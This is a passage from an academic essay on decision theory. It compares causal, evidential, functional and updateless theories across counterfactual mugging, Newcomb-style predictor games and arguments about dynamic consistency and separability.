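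The words "on finding money in the other room" are essential to the game, because without them some agents could not be predicted accurately. Suppose the predictor forecast only whether she would give in the other room, and her rule were to give in room H exactly when it held money and in room T exactly when it was empty. If H held money, she would give there, so T would hold money, she would not give in T, and H would be empty. If H were empty, she would not give there, so T would be empty, she would give in T, and H would hold money. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the same problem in Transparent Newcomb by making the prediction depend on the agent's whole decision rule, so that the predictor can consider how she would respond to one particular observation.

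### Counterfactual mugging

In both of these games, the agent may have to give whichever way the coin lands. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a one-sided game in which only one result of the toss leads to a choice. A perfectly reliable and honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on heads. (In Nesov's telling Omega asks on tails, which makes no difference.)

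Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who knew about the deal in time could sign a contract with a third party under which she would lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. But Nesov stipulates that she first hears of the game when the coin has already landed and Omega is asking for her money. He also rules out any future benefit. The deal is unique, she will never meet Omega again, and nothing else in the world will turn out differently whether she pays or not.

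Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, she can gain nothing by paying. A follower of CDT refuses because paying costs $100 and causes nothing good. A follower of EDT refuses because Omega pays out only on tails, so paying would bring no good news. Even a perfect correlation with her counterfactual copy would not change this. A follower of FDT who updates on the coin also refuses, since changing the output of her procedure would not change how the coin landed. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying looked best before the toss.

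This case is more demanding than the two symmetrical games. An agent who gives in both rooms, or who gives whenever she finds money, usually gains $900. An agent who pays Omega loses $100, and only a counterfactual copy would have benefited. The $4,950 average includes an outcome that she knows did not happen.

According to *counterfactual mugging*, people generally agree that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so, and disagree only about what to do without a commitment. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one participant argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when Omega asks, you should pay when Omega asks. Another objected that this describes the situation before the toss. They said that by the time Omega speaks, the two outcomes are no longer equally probable, and paying $100 does not improve the odds of receiving $10,000.

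Both participants seem right about the point in time they have in mind. Repeating the $4,950 calculation will not settle their disagreement, because the first assumes that the value of a disposition carries over to each act it produces, and the second denies this.

The discussion also turned up an earlier version of the problem, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 and attributed to Josh von Korff. In ancient Greece, a traveller meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day, and the god rewards travellers who would have given to a beggar. Because the meetings recur, a traveller could hope to profit from being generous. Nesov removes that reason to pay by stipulating that the deal is unique.

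Another participant questioned whether a policy of paying is worth adopting in advance. He imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Others replied that No-mega is far less likely than Omega once Omega has appeared. The $4,950 figure thus depends on an assumption about which predictors the agent might have met.

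The problem does not depend on Omega's strange behavior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game that it describes as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob expects her to hide every card, he says one half and she loses 25 cents.

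Showing a low card looks obviously better. But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card costs her only 25. Before drawing, she would commit to hiding every card. If she then drew a low one, keeping that commitment would mean giving up 25 cents for the sake of a copy who drew a high one. Alice wants to keep a secret from someone who understands her, which is common in bargaining and card games and doesn't require a strange offer based on a coin toss.

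### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes any commitment would come before the forecast and the toss. "FDT with updating" is the variant from MacDermott and colleagues. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which chooses among policies, belongs in the last row.

| | Two rooms, unseen forecast | Two rooms, money in view | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
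| Choice she would bind herself to | Give | Give | Pay |
| CDT | Keep | Keep | Refuse |
| EDT | Give, if giving raises the probability of a favourable forecast by more than 0.1 | Keep | Refuse |
| FDT with updating | Give, if one computation settles both rooms | Keep | Refuse |
| Updateless theory | Give | Give | Pay |

CDT shows the mismatch in all three games. EDT and updating FDT can avoid it while the forecast is hidden, but they show it when the agent can see the money or knows how the coin landed. The mismatch is therefore not unique to CDT.

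The defenders' diagnosis also needs correcting. All three games have a counterfactual copy, yet EDT and updating FDT have no mismatch in the first if the link between the rooms is strong. The other two games differ in that the agent has learned something that settles whether she gets the reward. While the forecast is hidden, her choice can still be evidence about it. Once she has seen the money or the coin, her choice bears only on the $100, according to a theory that takes this observation as given.

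The formulas that MacDermott and colleagues use show where the theories part. Let U be the agent's payoff, d an act, and o what she has observed. The notation do(d) means that one sets the act to d in a causal model and traces the effects. The theories then rank options by these quantities:

- CDT: E[U | do(d), o]
- EDT: E[U | d, o]
- FDT with updating: E[U | do(d), o], in a model that includes logical as well as causal dependence
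- updateless theories: E[U | rule] or E[U | do(rule)], where a rule says what to do for each possible observation, and o does not appear

The first three can disagree when the forecast is hidden because they connect the act to the rest of the world differently. They agree in the last two games because they all contain o. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent who wants to act as she would have bound herself to act must rank rules instead of acts, and must also stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she ranks rules but still takes it as given that the money is on the table, she will choose a rule under which she keeps her $100.

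Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to prefer ranking policies. An agent who ranks policies can always pick one that amounts to acting on her observations, but an agent who conditions on her observations can't always act as the best policy requires. This is correct for averages taken before the observation, but it gives someone who has seen the coin land heads no reason to still care about that average.

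### If the forecast comes before the commitment

The top row of the table depends on timing, at least for CDT, because CDT agents gain nothing by binding themselves after the forecast is made. Cooper and colleagues therefore use an evidential standard when they call one-boxing the best policy in advance.

A predictor might use some old information and some new. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats Newcomb's problem this way. Whether followers of EDT do better than followers of CDT depends on how much an agent's decision theory causally affects the prediction, compared with the ratio of the sums in the two boxes. If the effect is small enough, followers of CDT do better.

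The same reasoning gives a threshold for each of the games with a hidden reward. Let Δ be how much a commitment causally raises the probability of a favourable forecast. In the two-room game, a commitment to give in both rooms gains 1,000Δ dollars and costs $100, so a follower of CDT makes it only if Δ is more than 0.1. In counterfactual mugging, where the coin is fair, a commitment to pay gains 5,000Δ dollars and costs $50, so Δ must be more than 0.01. If the forecast is already fixed, Δ is zero, and a follower of CDT won't make either commitment, even if there is no charge for making it.

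She will not commit to giving in the game with visible money either. If the predictor has already decided where to put the money, that commitment gains her nothing and costs her $100 whenever she finds it.

Choosing policies does not remove this limit by itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that ranks policies by their causal effects. It refuses to pay in their ordinary blackmail case but still pays in retro blackmail, where the researcher holds the agent's original code. The updateless row of the table therefore holds for the causal version only if the agent's policy causally affects the forecast. The versions of updateless choice that also count evidence or logical dependence can recommend giving even when the forecast is old.

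An early forecast also changes which theories show a mismatch between plan and action. Suppose an agent hears about counterfactual mugging after Omega has made the forecast but before the toss. If she follows CDT, she will decline to bind herself and will refuse to pay on heads. She is consistent, although she gets nothing. If she follows EDT, she will want to bind herself, because deciding to do so is evidence that Omega has already forecast that she would pay. But if she can't bind herself and the coin lands heads, she will refuse to pay, despite having planned to.

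## Does evidential decision theory show the same mismatch?

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT plans to take one box and then takes it. Between 7:00 and 8:00 she learns nothing about what the opaque box holds, so taking one box is still just as strong evidence that the box is full, and she doesn't need a gunman. She would take one box even if the predictor had made the forecast before she was born.

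All this depends on the opaque box staying closed. Once a follower of EDT has seen what it holds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more to her whether it is full or empty. So when both boxes are transparent, she does as badly as a follower of CDT. Until she looks, even after the forecast, she would commit herself to leaving the $1,000 behind.

### Paying not to look

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a game called Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor, who is right 90% of the time, has forecast only how many boxes she will take.

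A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Looking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, and the expected value of looking is 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box, which has an expected value of $900,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to be kept from looking. A follower of CDT will look if it is free and then take both boxes.

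Wells points out that this conflicts with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that gathering more evidence before a decision is always rational if it costs almost nothing.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a similar game with a $1 fee and are fairly lenient about it. The fee at least stops the agent's later self from making a choice that she now expects to regret. The gunman whom a follower of CDT hires at 7:00 serves the same purpose.

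They think EDT does worse in a case where paying a fee has no benefit. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would decide the same way each time.

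John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, a red first light is sure to be followed by another red one, so the two lights must be either both red or green and then red. If both are red, the chance of torture is still 90%, because he rigged the second light and it adds no evidence. If the first is green and the second red, they cancel out and the chance is 50%. He can't tell which sequence he is in, so his confidence falls to somewhere between 50% and 90%. A follower of EDT pays the dollar to lower that confidence, although the coin has already landed and no later choice depends on the lights. Followers of CDT and FDT don't pay.

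The case also produces a mismatch. Before any light appears, John's chance of torture is one half whether he plans to pay or not, so he would bind himself not to pay. Once he sees a red light, he pays. No predictor is involved, and Isaacs and Levinstein say that twins who are sure to choose alike could replace the memory loss. But they acknowledge that the calculation assumes a contested view of what someone should believe when he does not know which round he is in. On one rival view, paying does not lower John's probability of torture, so he has no reason to pay.

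### Desire Reflection

In 2008 Frank Arntzenius proposed a principle that rules out many foreseeable changes of mind. It extends a familiar requirement on belief, that a rational person's probability for something today should equal the probability she expects to have for it tomorrow. Desire Reflection makes the same demand of preferences. If Des₁(X) and Des₂(X) measure how desirable X is to her at an earlier and a later time, and E₁ is her expectation at the earlier time, then

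Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, which says that learning new evidence and conditionalising on it should never by itself produce a violation. To see its appeal, suppose a friend shares all your beliefs and values but has learned something he isn't allowed to tell you, so he can only advise you what to do. You should surely take his advice, and a later self who has merely learned more is in the same position.

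A follower of EDT breaks even the weaker version. In front of a closed box she prefers to take one, and she knows that after looking she will prefer to take two. The cause lies in her conditional probabilities. Let i stand for the different things she might learn. Before she learns anything, the probability of an outcome O given an act A is

P(O | A) = Σᵢ P(i | A) · P(O | A, i)

and the value that she expects this probability to have afterwards is

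Σᵢ P(i) · P(O | A, i)

These can differ only if P(i | A) differs from P(i), meaning that her act is evidence about what she will learn. Her act is such evidence in Viewcomb, because taking one box is a sign that she would have seen the million if she had looked.

CDT weighs the results of an act by P(k), the probability of each causal hypothesis, without conditioning on the act. The expected future value of an unconditional probability always equals its present value, so Arntzenius concludes that standard CDT satisfies the weaker principle. The hypotheses must be detailed enough that each one, together with an act, determines the outcome or at least its chance.

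This result supports CDT less than it seems to. Between 7:00 and 8:00, a follower of CDT switches from favouring one box to favouring two, and she can foresee the switch. This is CDT's best-known mismatch, and Desire Reflection at full strength rules it out. The weaker version, which separates the two theories, allows it because she has learned nothing and has only lost her influence over the forecast.

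Arntzenius also offered a betting example in which EDT seems to cost its followers money. Two baseball teams play a long series of games, of which the Yankees win 90%. Before each game the agent must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she follows EDT and hears that she will win, she compares winning $2 on the Red Sox with winning $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she compares losing $1 on the Red Sox with losing $2 on the Yankees. The Red Sox bet is better in both comparisons, so she makes it every time and steadily loses money. According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT ignores the announcement,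 bets on the Yankees and steadily gains money.

Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price objected that this comparison mixes two points of view, and Wells agrees with them. Before the announcement, the agent expects the Yankees bet to do better, and EDT recommends it. After the announcement, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox come out $1 ahead of those who bet on the Yankees. So at both points EDT recommends the bet that its follower expects to do better.

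That answers the charge about money but doesn't remove the change of mind, since she would still pay to silence the predictor before the series starts. Wells shows that a follower of CDT would pay as well. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox. CDT favors betting on the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win, and therefore that she will bet on the Red Sox. She can't expect to bet on the Yankees reliably, so she too would rather not hear the announcement.

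### A fair coin and a light

Followers of EDT don't end up poorer than followers of CDT in Viewcomb either. They usually have more money, even after paying a large fee, because the predictor rewards people who take one box. Wells therefore designed a game, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which nobody's disposition affects the prize.

A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Without further information, everyone takes it for free. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light. If the box holds the check and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the light is on. If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off. In the other two cases, a second fair coin decides. The agent can look at the light for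 free or pay $2,000 not to see it.

If the predictor never errs, EDT assigns these values to the two ways of taking the box, leaving out the fee:

| What she knows | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it holds the check, while taking it for free leaves a one-third chance that it holds the bill. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign that it holds the bill, while paying leaves a one-third chance that it holds the check. So she pays $3,000 whatever she sees, even though before she looks she prefers not to pay. The ranking is the same if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

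The rows are consistent with one another because the act is evidence about the light. If she pays for the box, the light is on with probability 1/4, and 0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $3,667 comes to −$2,000. If she takes it for free, the probability is 3/4, and the average is $1,000. Once she has seen the light, her choice can no longer tell her which row she is in. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.)

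A follower of EDT foresees all this and pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free because doing so leaves her $3,000 better off whatever it contains, and gains $1,000 on average.

An evidentialist might reply that she does badly only because she can't bind herself. If she could bind herself to looking and then taking the box for free, she would do as well as anyone. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't bind themselves in this game either, and don't need to. He adds in a footnote that an agent who could ensure that she follows CDT's advice here would have reason to do so by EDT's own standard. The agent keeps her values and memory throughout, so this is the kind of reflective instability that critics hold against CDT.

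Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four decision problems that the example could describe and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers his own case, in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up worse off.

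Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports the reasoning behind this: when the agents decide whether to pay the $2,000, each knows which theory she will follow later, so they have different evidence and are not in the same situation. Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can give this reply, because evidentialists compare winnings in Newcomb's problem even though the agents there also have different evidence. The person about to take two boxes thinks the opaque box is empty, and the person about to take one thinks it is full.

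Ahmed's reply may show that the comparison of winnings is unfair, but it doesn't remove the mismatch, because the evidence that sets the follower of EDT apart is her knowledge that she will pay for the box if she sees the light, and she now wants to prevent that payment.

### A signal that gives the coin away

Weatherson built another game to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A player called Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A reliable predictor called Demon, who has already forecast Chooser's whole strategy but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. On heads, everyone should announce Up, which pays 40 units if Demon guesses correctly and 400 if not, while Down pays nothing. On tails, these are the average payoffs:

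| | Demon expected Up on tails | Demon expected Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser announces Up | 34 | 40 |
| Chooser announces Down | 22 | 44 |

With a reliable Demon, a follower of EDT who sees tails expects 34 from announcing Up and 44 from announcing Down, so she announces Down. Her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, Demon always guesses correctly, and she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. If she had announced Up on both heads and tails, Demon would have had to guess at random, and her average would have been 127.

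Before the toss, then, she would bind herself to announcing Up whatever she saw. On tails she would lose 10 units so that a counterfactual copy who saw heads would gain 180. Alice faced the same choice when she drew a low card. Chooser's beliefs also no longer depend on her theory, since everyone announces Up on heads and everyone knows it.

Defenders of CDT disagree about this game. Under Gallow's version of CDT, Chooser adds up each row on tails and announces Up because 74 is more than 66, so she gets the average of 127. Under Arntzenius's version, she announces Down, as a follower of EDT does.

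Gallow's version does well here partly by luck. If the prize of 400 were only 30, announcing Up on both results would average 34.5, while the strategy that reveals the coin would still average 42. A follower of Gallow's version would bind herself to the second strategy if she could before Demon's forecast, but on seeing tails she would announce Up, because the table for tails is unchanged. She would then face the mismatch instead of the follower of EDT. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use winnings to choose between theories, since the winner may depend on a number that neither theory uses at the point where they disagree. He doesn't present his game as an argument against EDT.

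### Plans as conditionals

Examples show that EDT can fail, but not how widely. Gerard Rothfus studied this question in *Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision* (2020), and Huttegger and Rothfus restate his results in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (2021). They call an agent dynamically consistent if, whenever she judges a plan acceptable at the start, she still judges the rest of it acceptable at every later point she reaches by following it.

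One of Rothfus's results favours EDT. When an EDT agent takes a step she has chosen, her ranking of the plans that begin with that step never changes, because she had already counted the step as part of each plan. Her ranking can change only when she learns something else about the world. So an EDT agent is consistent in any problem where she learns only which moves she has made.

Where she does learn something, the answer depends on what a plan is. EDT assigns values to propositions, so the plan "if the light is on, take the box for free, and if it is off, take it for free" must be a proposition too. Rothfus first reads "if" as the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The plan then means that either the light is on and she takes the box for free, or it is off and she takes it for free. He shows that EDT is inconsistent under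 this reading, because one "either-or" can be better news than another, even if it is worse in each case, if it makes the better case more likely.

Newcomb Coin Toss fits this pattern exactly. Whether the light is on or off, taking the box for free is worse than paying, but it is better news overall because it suggests that the light is on.

Huttegger and Rothfus propose a repair that uses the philosopher Richard Bradley's account of indicative conditionals, which concern what is the case if something is in fact true. They imagine someone with low self-esteem who hopes to work at a prestigious law firm. She thinks that if the firm *were* to offer her a job, she should accept. But an actual offer would convince her that the job was less impressive than she had supposed, so if she *does* get one, she should decline. Huttegger and Rothfus argue that plans are about what to do on actually learning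 something, so they should be understood using the indicative "if".

They require two things of such conditionals, where V is the value that EDT assigns:

- "If a, then b" is at least as good as "if a, then c" exactly when V(a and b) is at least as high as V(a and c).
- When exactly one of several conditions must hold, the value of a plan that covers them all is the sum of the values of its separate conditionals.

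From these they prove that followers of EDT are dynamically consistent. If a plan is best overall, each part must be best for its own condition, since otherwise replacing that part with a better one would improve the plan. Each part then remains best when the agent learns that its condition holds.

In Newcomb Coin Toss, however, the repair changes the plan but not the act. Paying $3,000 is better whether the light is on or off, so the highest-ranked plan for what to do after looking is now to pay either way. She carries out this plan, and people who do so lose $2,000 on average.

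The repair also doesn't remove her reason to bind herself. She can give a proxy irrevocable instructions to take the box for free, and EDT still values that act at $1,000 before she looks at the light. Huttegger and Rothfus make her earlier and later rankings of plans agree, but the choice she would bind herself to still differs from the one she would make if she were not bound.

### What the agent has to learn

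CDT can produce a mismatch without new information. The follower who wants one box at 7:00 and two at 8:00 has learned nothing unexpected, and Schwarz found forms of CDT whose followers abandon a plan even when they receive no relevant information between choices. Rothfus's result rules this out for EDT, whose followers must first see the money, the light or the coin. Dynamic inconsistency may extend well beyond these two theories, as *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues from two general postulates.

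A follower of EDT may abandon her plan after learning something, even if her choice is no evidence about what she learns. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair whatever she is disposed to do. A policy of paying is worth −$100 to her after heads and $10,000 after tails. The average is $4,950, which is also the value she assigned to the policy before the toss, so she satisfies Desire Reflection. She still refuses to pay after heads. Only heads turns her against the plan, and it does so because her payoff after tails depends on what she would have done after heads.

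In Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss, by contrast, every possible observation turns a follower of EDT against her plan. There is no counterfactual copy in either game, because the predictor forecasts her actual choice. Blaming the mismatch on payments for what a copy would have done therefore does not explain why a follower of EDT pays $2,000 not to see a light, in a game where a follower of CDT looks at it and does as she planned.

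## Is there a proof that no theory escapes?

Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to pay in counterfactual mugging, and both refuse after heads. A short argument explains why theories that differ so much agree here. It has three premises:

1. Once an agent has learned something, she ranks her options only by outcomes that are still possible.
2. If one option then pays more for certain, she takes it. An option pays more for certain if its worst remaining outcome is better than the other option's best.
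3. In advance, she ranks policies by expected payoff, and she counts how the predictor will respond to each policy.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has the higher expected payoff, so by premise 3 she would bind herself to pay. After heads, the $10,000 is no longer possible. If she pays, she loses $100, and if she refuses, she loses nothing. Under premise 1, she considers only these two results, so by premise 2 she refuses. Anyone who satisfies all three premises therefore shows the mismatch.

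The argument holds no matter how the agent connects acts with outcomes. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* describes EDT and CDT as two rules for supposing that an agent performs an act. The two rules can assign different probabilities to the remaining possibilities, but paying costs $100 in every one of them, so the average is −$100 whatever the probabilities are.

Premise 2 is weaker than the principle that she should take an option if it does better in every state of the world. That principle would require two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so followers of EDT reject it. They can accept premise 2, because two-boxing does not pay more for certain in the premise's sense. Two-boxing might bring only $1,000, and one-boxing might bring $1,000,000. For the same reason, the argument does not apply to the two-room game with an unseen forecast, where a follower of EDT can avoid the mismatch.

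### Where the argument applies

The argument also works without a counterfactual copy. In Viewcomb, the predictor forecasts how many boxes the agent will actually take. Before the forecast, she would commit to taking one box whatever she sees. Once she has looked, taking both boxes is certain to pay $1,000 more than taking one. The three premises therefore imply a mismatch here too.

A formula shows what the two games have in common. Let r be a policy, o something the agent might observe, and v(o, r) the expected payoff of following r once she has observed o. The value of the policy in advance is

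V(r) = Σₒ P(o | r) · v(o, r)

Suppose that P(o | r) is the same for every policy, and that v(o, r) depends only on what r prescribes at o. If a policy prescribes an inferior act at some observation that might occur, replacing that act raises one term of the sum and leaves the others unchanged. The best policy therefore prescribes the best act at each such observation, and there is no mismatch.

In counterfactual mugging, a fair coin fixes the probabilities, but the payoff after tails depends on what the policy prescribes after heads. In Viewcomb, the payoff after each observation depends only on the act prescribed for that observation, but the agent's policy affects how likely she is to see the million. So payment for what a counterfactual copy would have done is one of several sources of the mismatch.

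### Giving up a premise

An agent who rejects premise 1 lets outcomes she knows did not happen count in her choice, as updateless agents do.

Rejecting premise 2 means accepting less money for certain. Supposing that the agent values something besides money, such as being the kind of person who pays, does not make this reasonable, because the dollar figures are then not her full payoffs and Omega can raise the price. If paying gives her satisfaction worth $150, Omega can ask for $300. A policy of paying is still worth $4,925 in advance, and after heads she still prefers to refuse.

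If a follower of CDT can bind herself only after the forecast is made, she ranks policies while holding the forecast fixed, and so rejects premise 3. This avoids the mismatch in counterfactual mugging, but holding a forecast fixed can produce a mismatch in other cases.

Schwarz gives an example in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, in which an agent chooses between two doors. Behind the left door is a transparent box with $7 in it. Behind the right door are two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and anyone who goes in must take exactly one. A psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if she found herself in that room, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

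Suppose the agent trusts the psychologist, is sure that she will go left, and has no idea which opaque box she would take if she went right. If she follows CDT and ranks whole plans, going left is best, at $7, because going right is worth $5 whichever box she plans to take. But when she considers only which door to open, going right is worth $10, because she knows that she would take the box with the $10. The plan she is sure to follow therefore starts with an act worth $3 less than the alternative. This happens without a coin toss and without her learning anything, but the contents of the boxes do depend on what she would do in a room she never enters. A follower of EDT avoids the problem, because she treats a plan to go right and take the black box as evidence that the black box holds the $10.

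### Separability and decision trees

Premise 1 expresses separability, the assumption that the value of options at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from there. A decision tree is a diagram with squares for choices and circles for points where the agent learns something it was uncertain about. Each complete path through the tree ends in a consequence.

The economist Peter Hammond built a defence of expected utility on such trees in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Rothfus, in his 2020 dissertation *The Logic of Planning*, calls Hammond's work the classic source for arguments of this kind. Hammond required that consequences alone explain an agent's behaviour in a tree, and that she behave at each later point as she would if the tree began there. He showed that an agent who meets these requirements in every finite tree must rank options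 consistently and satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, her ranking of two prospects does not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. If continuity is also assumed, she must maximise expected utility.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, present the argument in reverse, starting from someone who violates a separability condition called Event Dominance. The condition says that if one act is at least as good as another whatever event occurs, and better in some event, then it is better overall. Suppose someone prefers f to g if E occurs and also if E does not occur, but prefers g to f before she knows. Bradley and Stefánsson add two assumptions:

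- **Consequentialism:** her choice at any moment depends only on what could occur later.
- **Reduction:** she ranks plans as she ranks the one-off acts that would yield the same consequences in every case.

By Reduction, she plans to choose g whatever happens. By Consequentialism, she chooses f whatever happens. She never carries out the plan.

An EDT agent playing Newcomb Coin Toss fits this description, where f is paying for the box and g is taking it for free.

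Counterfactual mugging breaks the argument at another point. The agent's preferences about money satisfy Event Dominance. After heads she does better with a policy of refusing, and after tails with a policy of paying. But the case violates an assumption about the decision tree. In an ordinary tree, two plans that differ only in what they prescribe after heads have the same consequences after tails. Here their consequences after tails differ, because Omega's payment depends on what the plan prescribes after heads.

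An ordinary tree can't represent this problem, because the chance of a favourable forecast depends on what the agent would do later. Suppose we add the forecast as a chance event before the toss, favourable with probability q. Paying is then worth 5,000q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000q, so refusing is the best plan from the start and there is no mismatch. But this tree gives both policies the same q, whereas Omega's forecast is favourable if her policy is to pay and unfavourable if it is to refuse. Hammond's theorem therefore can't settle what she should do when Omega asks for the money, since the problem lies outside the class of trees he considers.

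### Machina, McClennen and the untaken branch

Economists and philosophers were already debating separability, independently of predictors, because many people's attitudes to risk and fairness violate it. They distinguish three ways to face a sequence of choices. As Bradley and Stefánsson describe them, a *myopic* agent does whatever looks best at each moment, a *sophisticated* agent predicts her later choices and plans around them, and a *resolute* agent adopts a plan and sticks to it.

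A myopic agent plans to pay Omega and then refuses. A sophisticated agent foresees that she will refuse, so she does not plan to pay unless she can bind herself. If a resolute agent decided before the toss that she would pay, she pays.

Whether the sophisticated agent is dynamically consistent depends on the definition. Bradley and Stefánsson count her as consistent because she carries out the plan she chose. They note that Siniscalchi treats dynamic consistency as a property of preferences, so even a sophisticated agent can lack it. In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) calls sophistication "consistent planning", which theorists usually interpret as a game among one person's successive selves. Sophistication doesn't remove the mismatch that matters for reflective stability, because the agent would still pay up to $4,950 before the toss to bind herself.

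The economist Mark Machina rejected separability in a 1989 article on dynamic consistency. He used the example of a mother with one treat and two children, which is a variant of one from Peter Diamond. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version of Diamond's example, someone can give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a coin to decide. She doesn't mind who gets it, but prefers to toss the coin because this gives each of them a chance.

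Suppose the coin favours Bobbie. If only what lies ahead matters, she faces the same choice as before, so she should prefer a second toss to handing over the good, and then a third. Machina answers that Robbie has already had his chance. That chance is part of what happened, even though he lost, and someone with such preferences should not evaluate the rest of the tree as if it stood alone.

*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating* quotes Machina's view that today's preference is an update of yesterday's, but resists the idea that this update should depend on commitments made for other branches. It examines cases where such commitments seem to matter and traces each to a confounding factor, such as an extraneous commitment or a hidden node in the tree. The case of Robbie and Bobbie could also involve a confounding factor. If someone cares whether a procedure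 was fair, giving Bobbie the good after a toss is a different consequence from giving it to him outright, and a fuller description of the consequences might make the tree separable again. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes in this way or abandon the separability condition, but argue that either way, one may rationally care about how chances are distributed.

Machina's answer alone does not give an agent a reason to pay Omega. Suppose that after heads she still counts the tails branch at its original probability of one half, but holds the forecast fixed. If the forecast was favourable, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $5,000. If it was unfavourable, paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth nothing. The tails branch adds the same amount to both options, so it does not affect the choice of someone who simply wants more money. To favour paying,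 she must also treat what happens on tails as depending on what she does now. Robbie's lost chance, by contrast, does not depend on any later choice.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On his view, having adopted a plan can give an agent a reason to carry it out, even when she would not choose the rest of it if she started afresh. An agent who had planned to pay would therefore pay. In Nesov's version, however, she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. She made no earlier resolution, so she would have to honour one that she *would* have made. Updateless theories require this, so they go further than McClennen does.

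### Rothfus's result

Arguments about fairness and risk concern unusual preferences, whereas the dispute over CDT and EDT concerns agents who may care only about money. In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, Rothfus generalises from this dispute. He argues that any theory satisfying two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent under the epistemic assumptions that support the same charge against CDT and EDT. The result depends on the postulates and the epistemic assumptions, so someone who wants to avoid the conclusion can challenge either.

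Not all of the charges depend on counterfactual copies. In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance, for example, the predictor forecasts what the agent actually does. In a 2018 talk, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, Rothfus took the charge against CDT from Ahmed and used an example from Skyrms to argue that EDT does little better.

One way to restore consistency is to deny that a rational agent could hold the beliefs that the charges require. In his dissertation, Rothfus defends a principle called Autonomy, which requires an agent to treat her acts as evidence only for what she thinks they cause. He shows how to turn a causalist's violations of Autonomy into dynamic inconsistencies, and proves that causalists who satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent. For such agents, CDT and EDT recommend the same acts.

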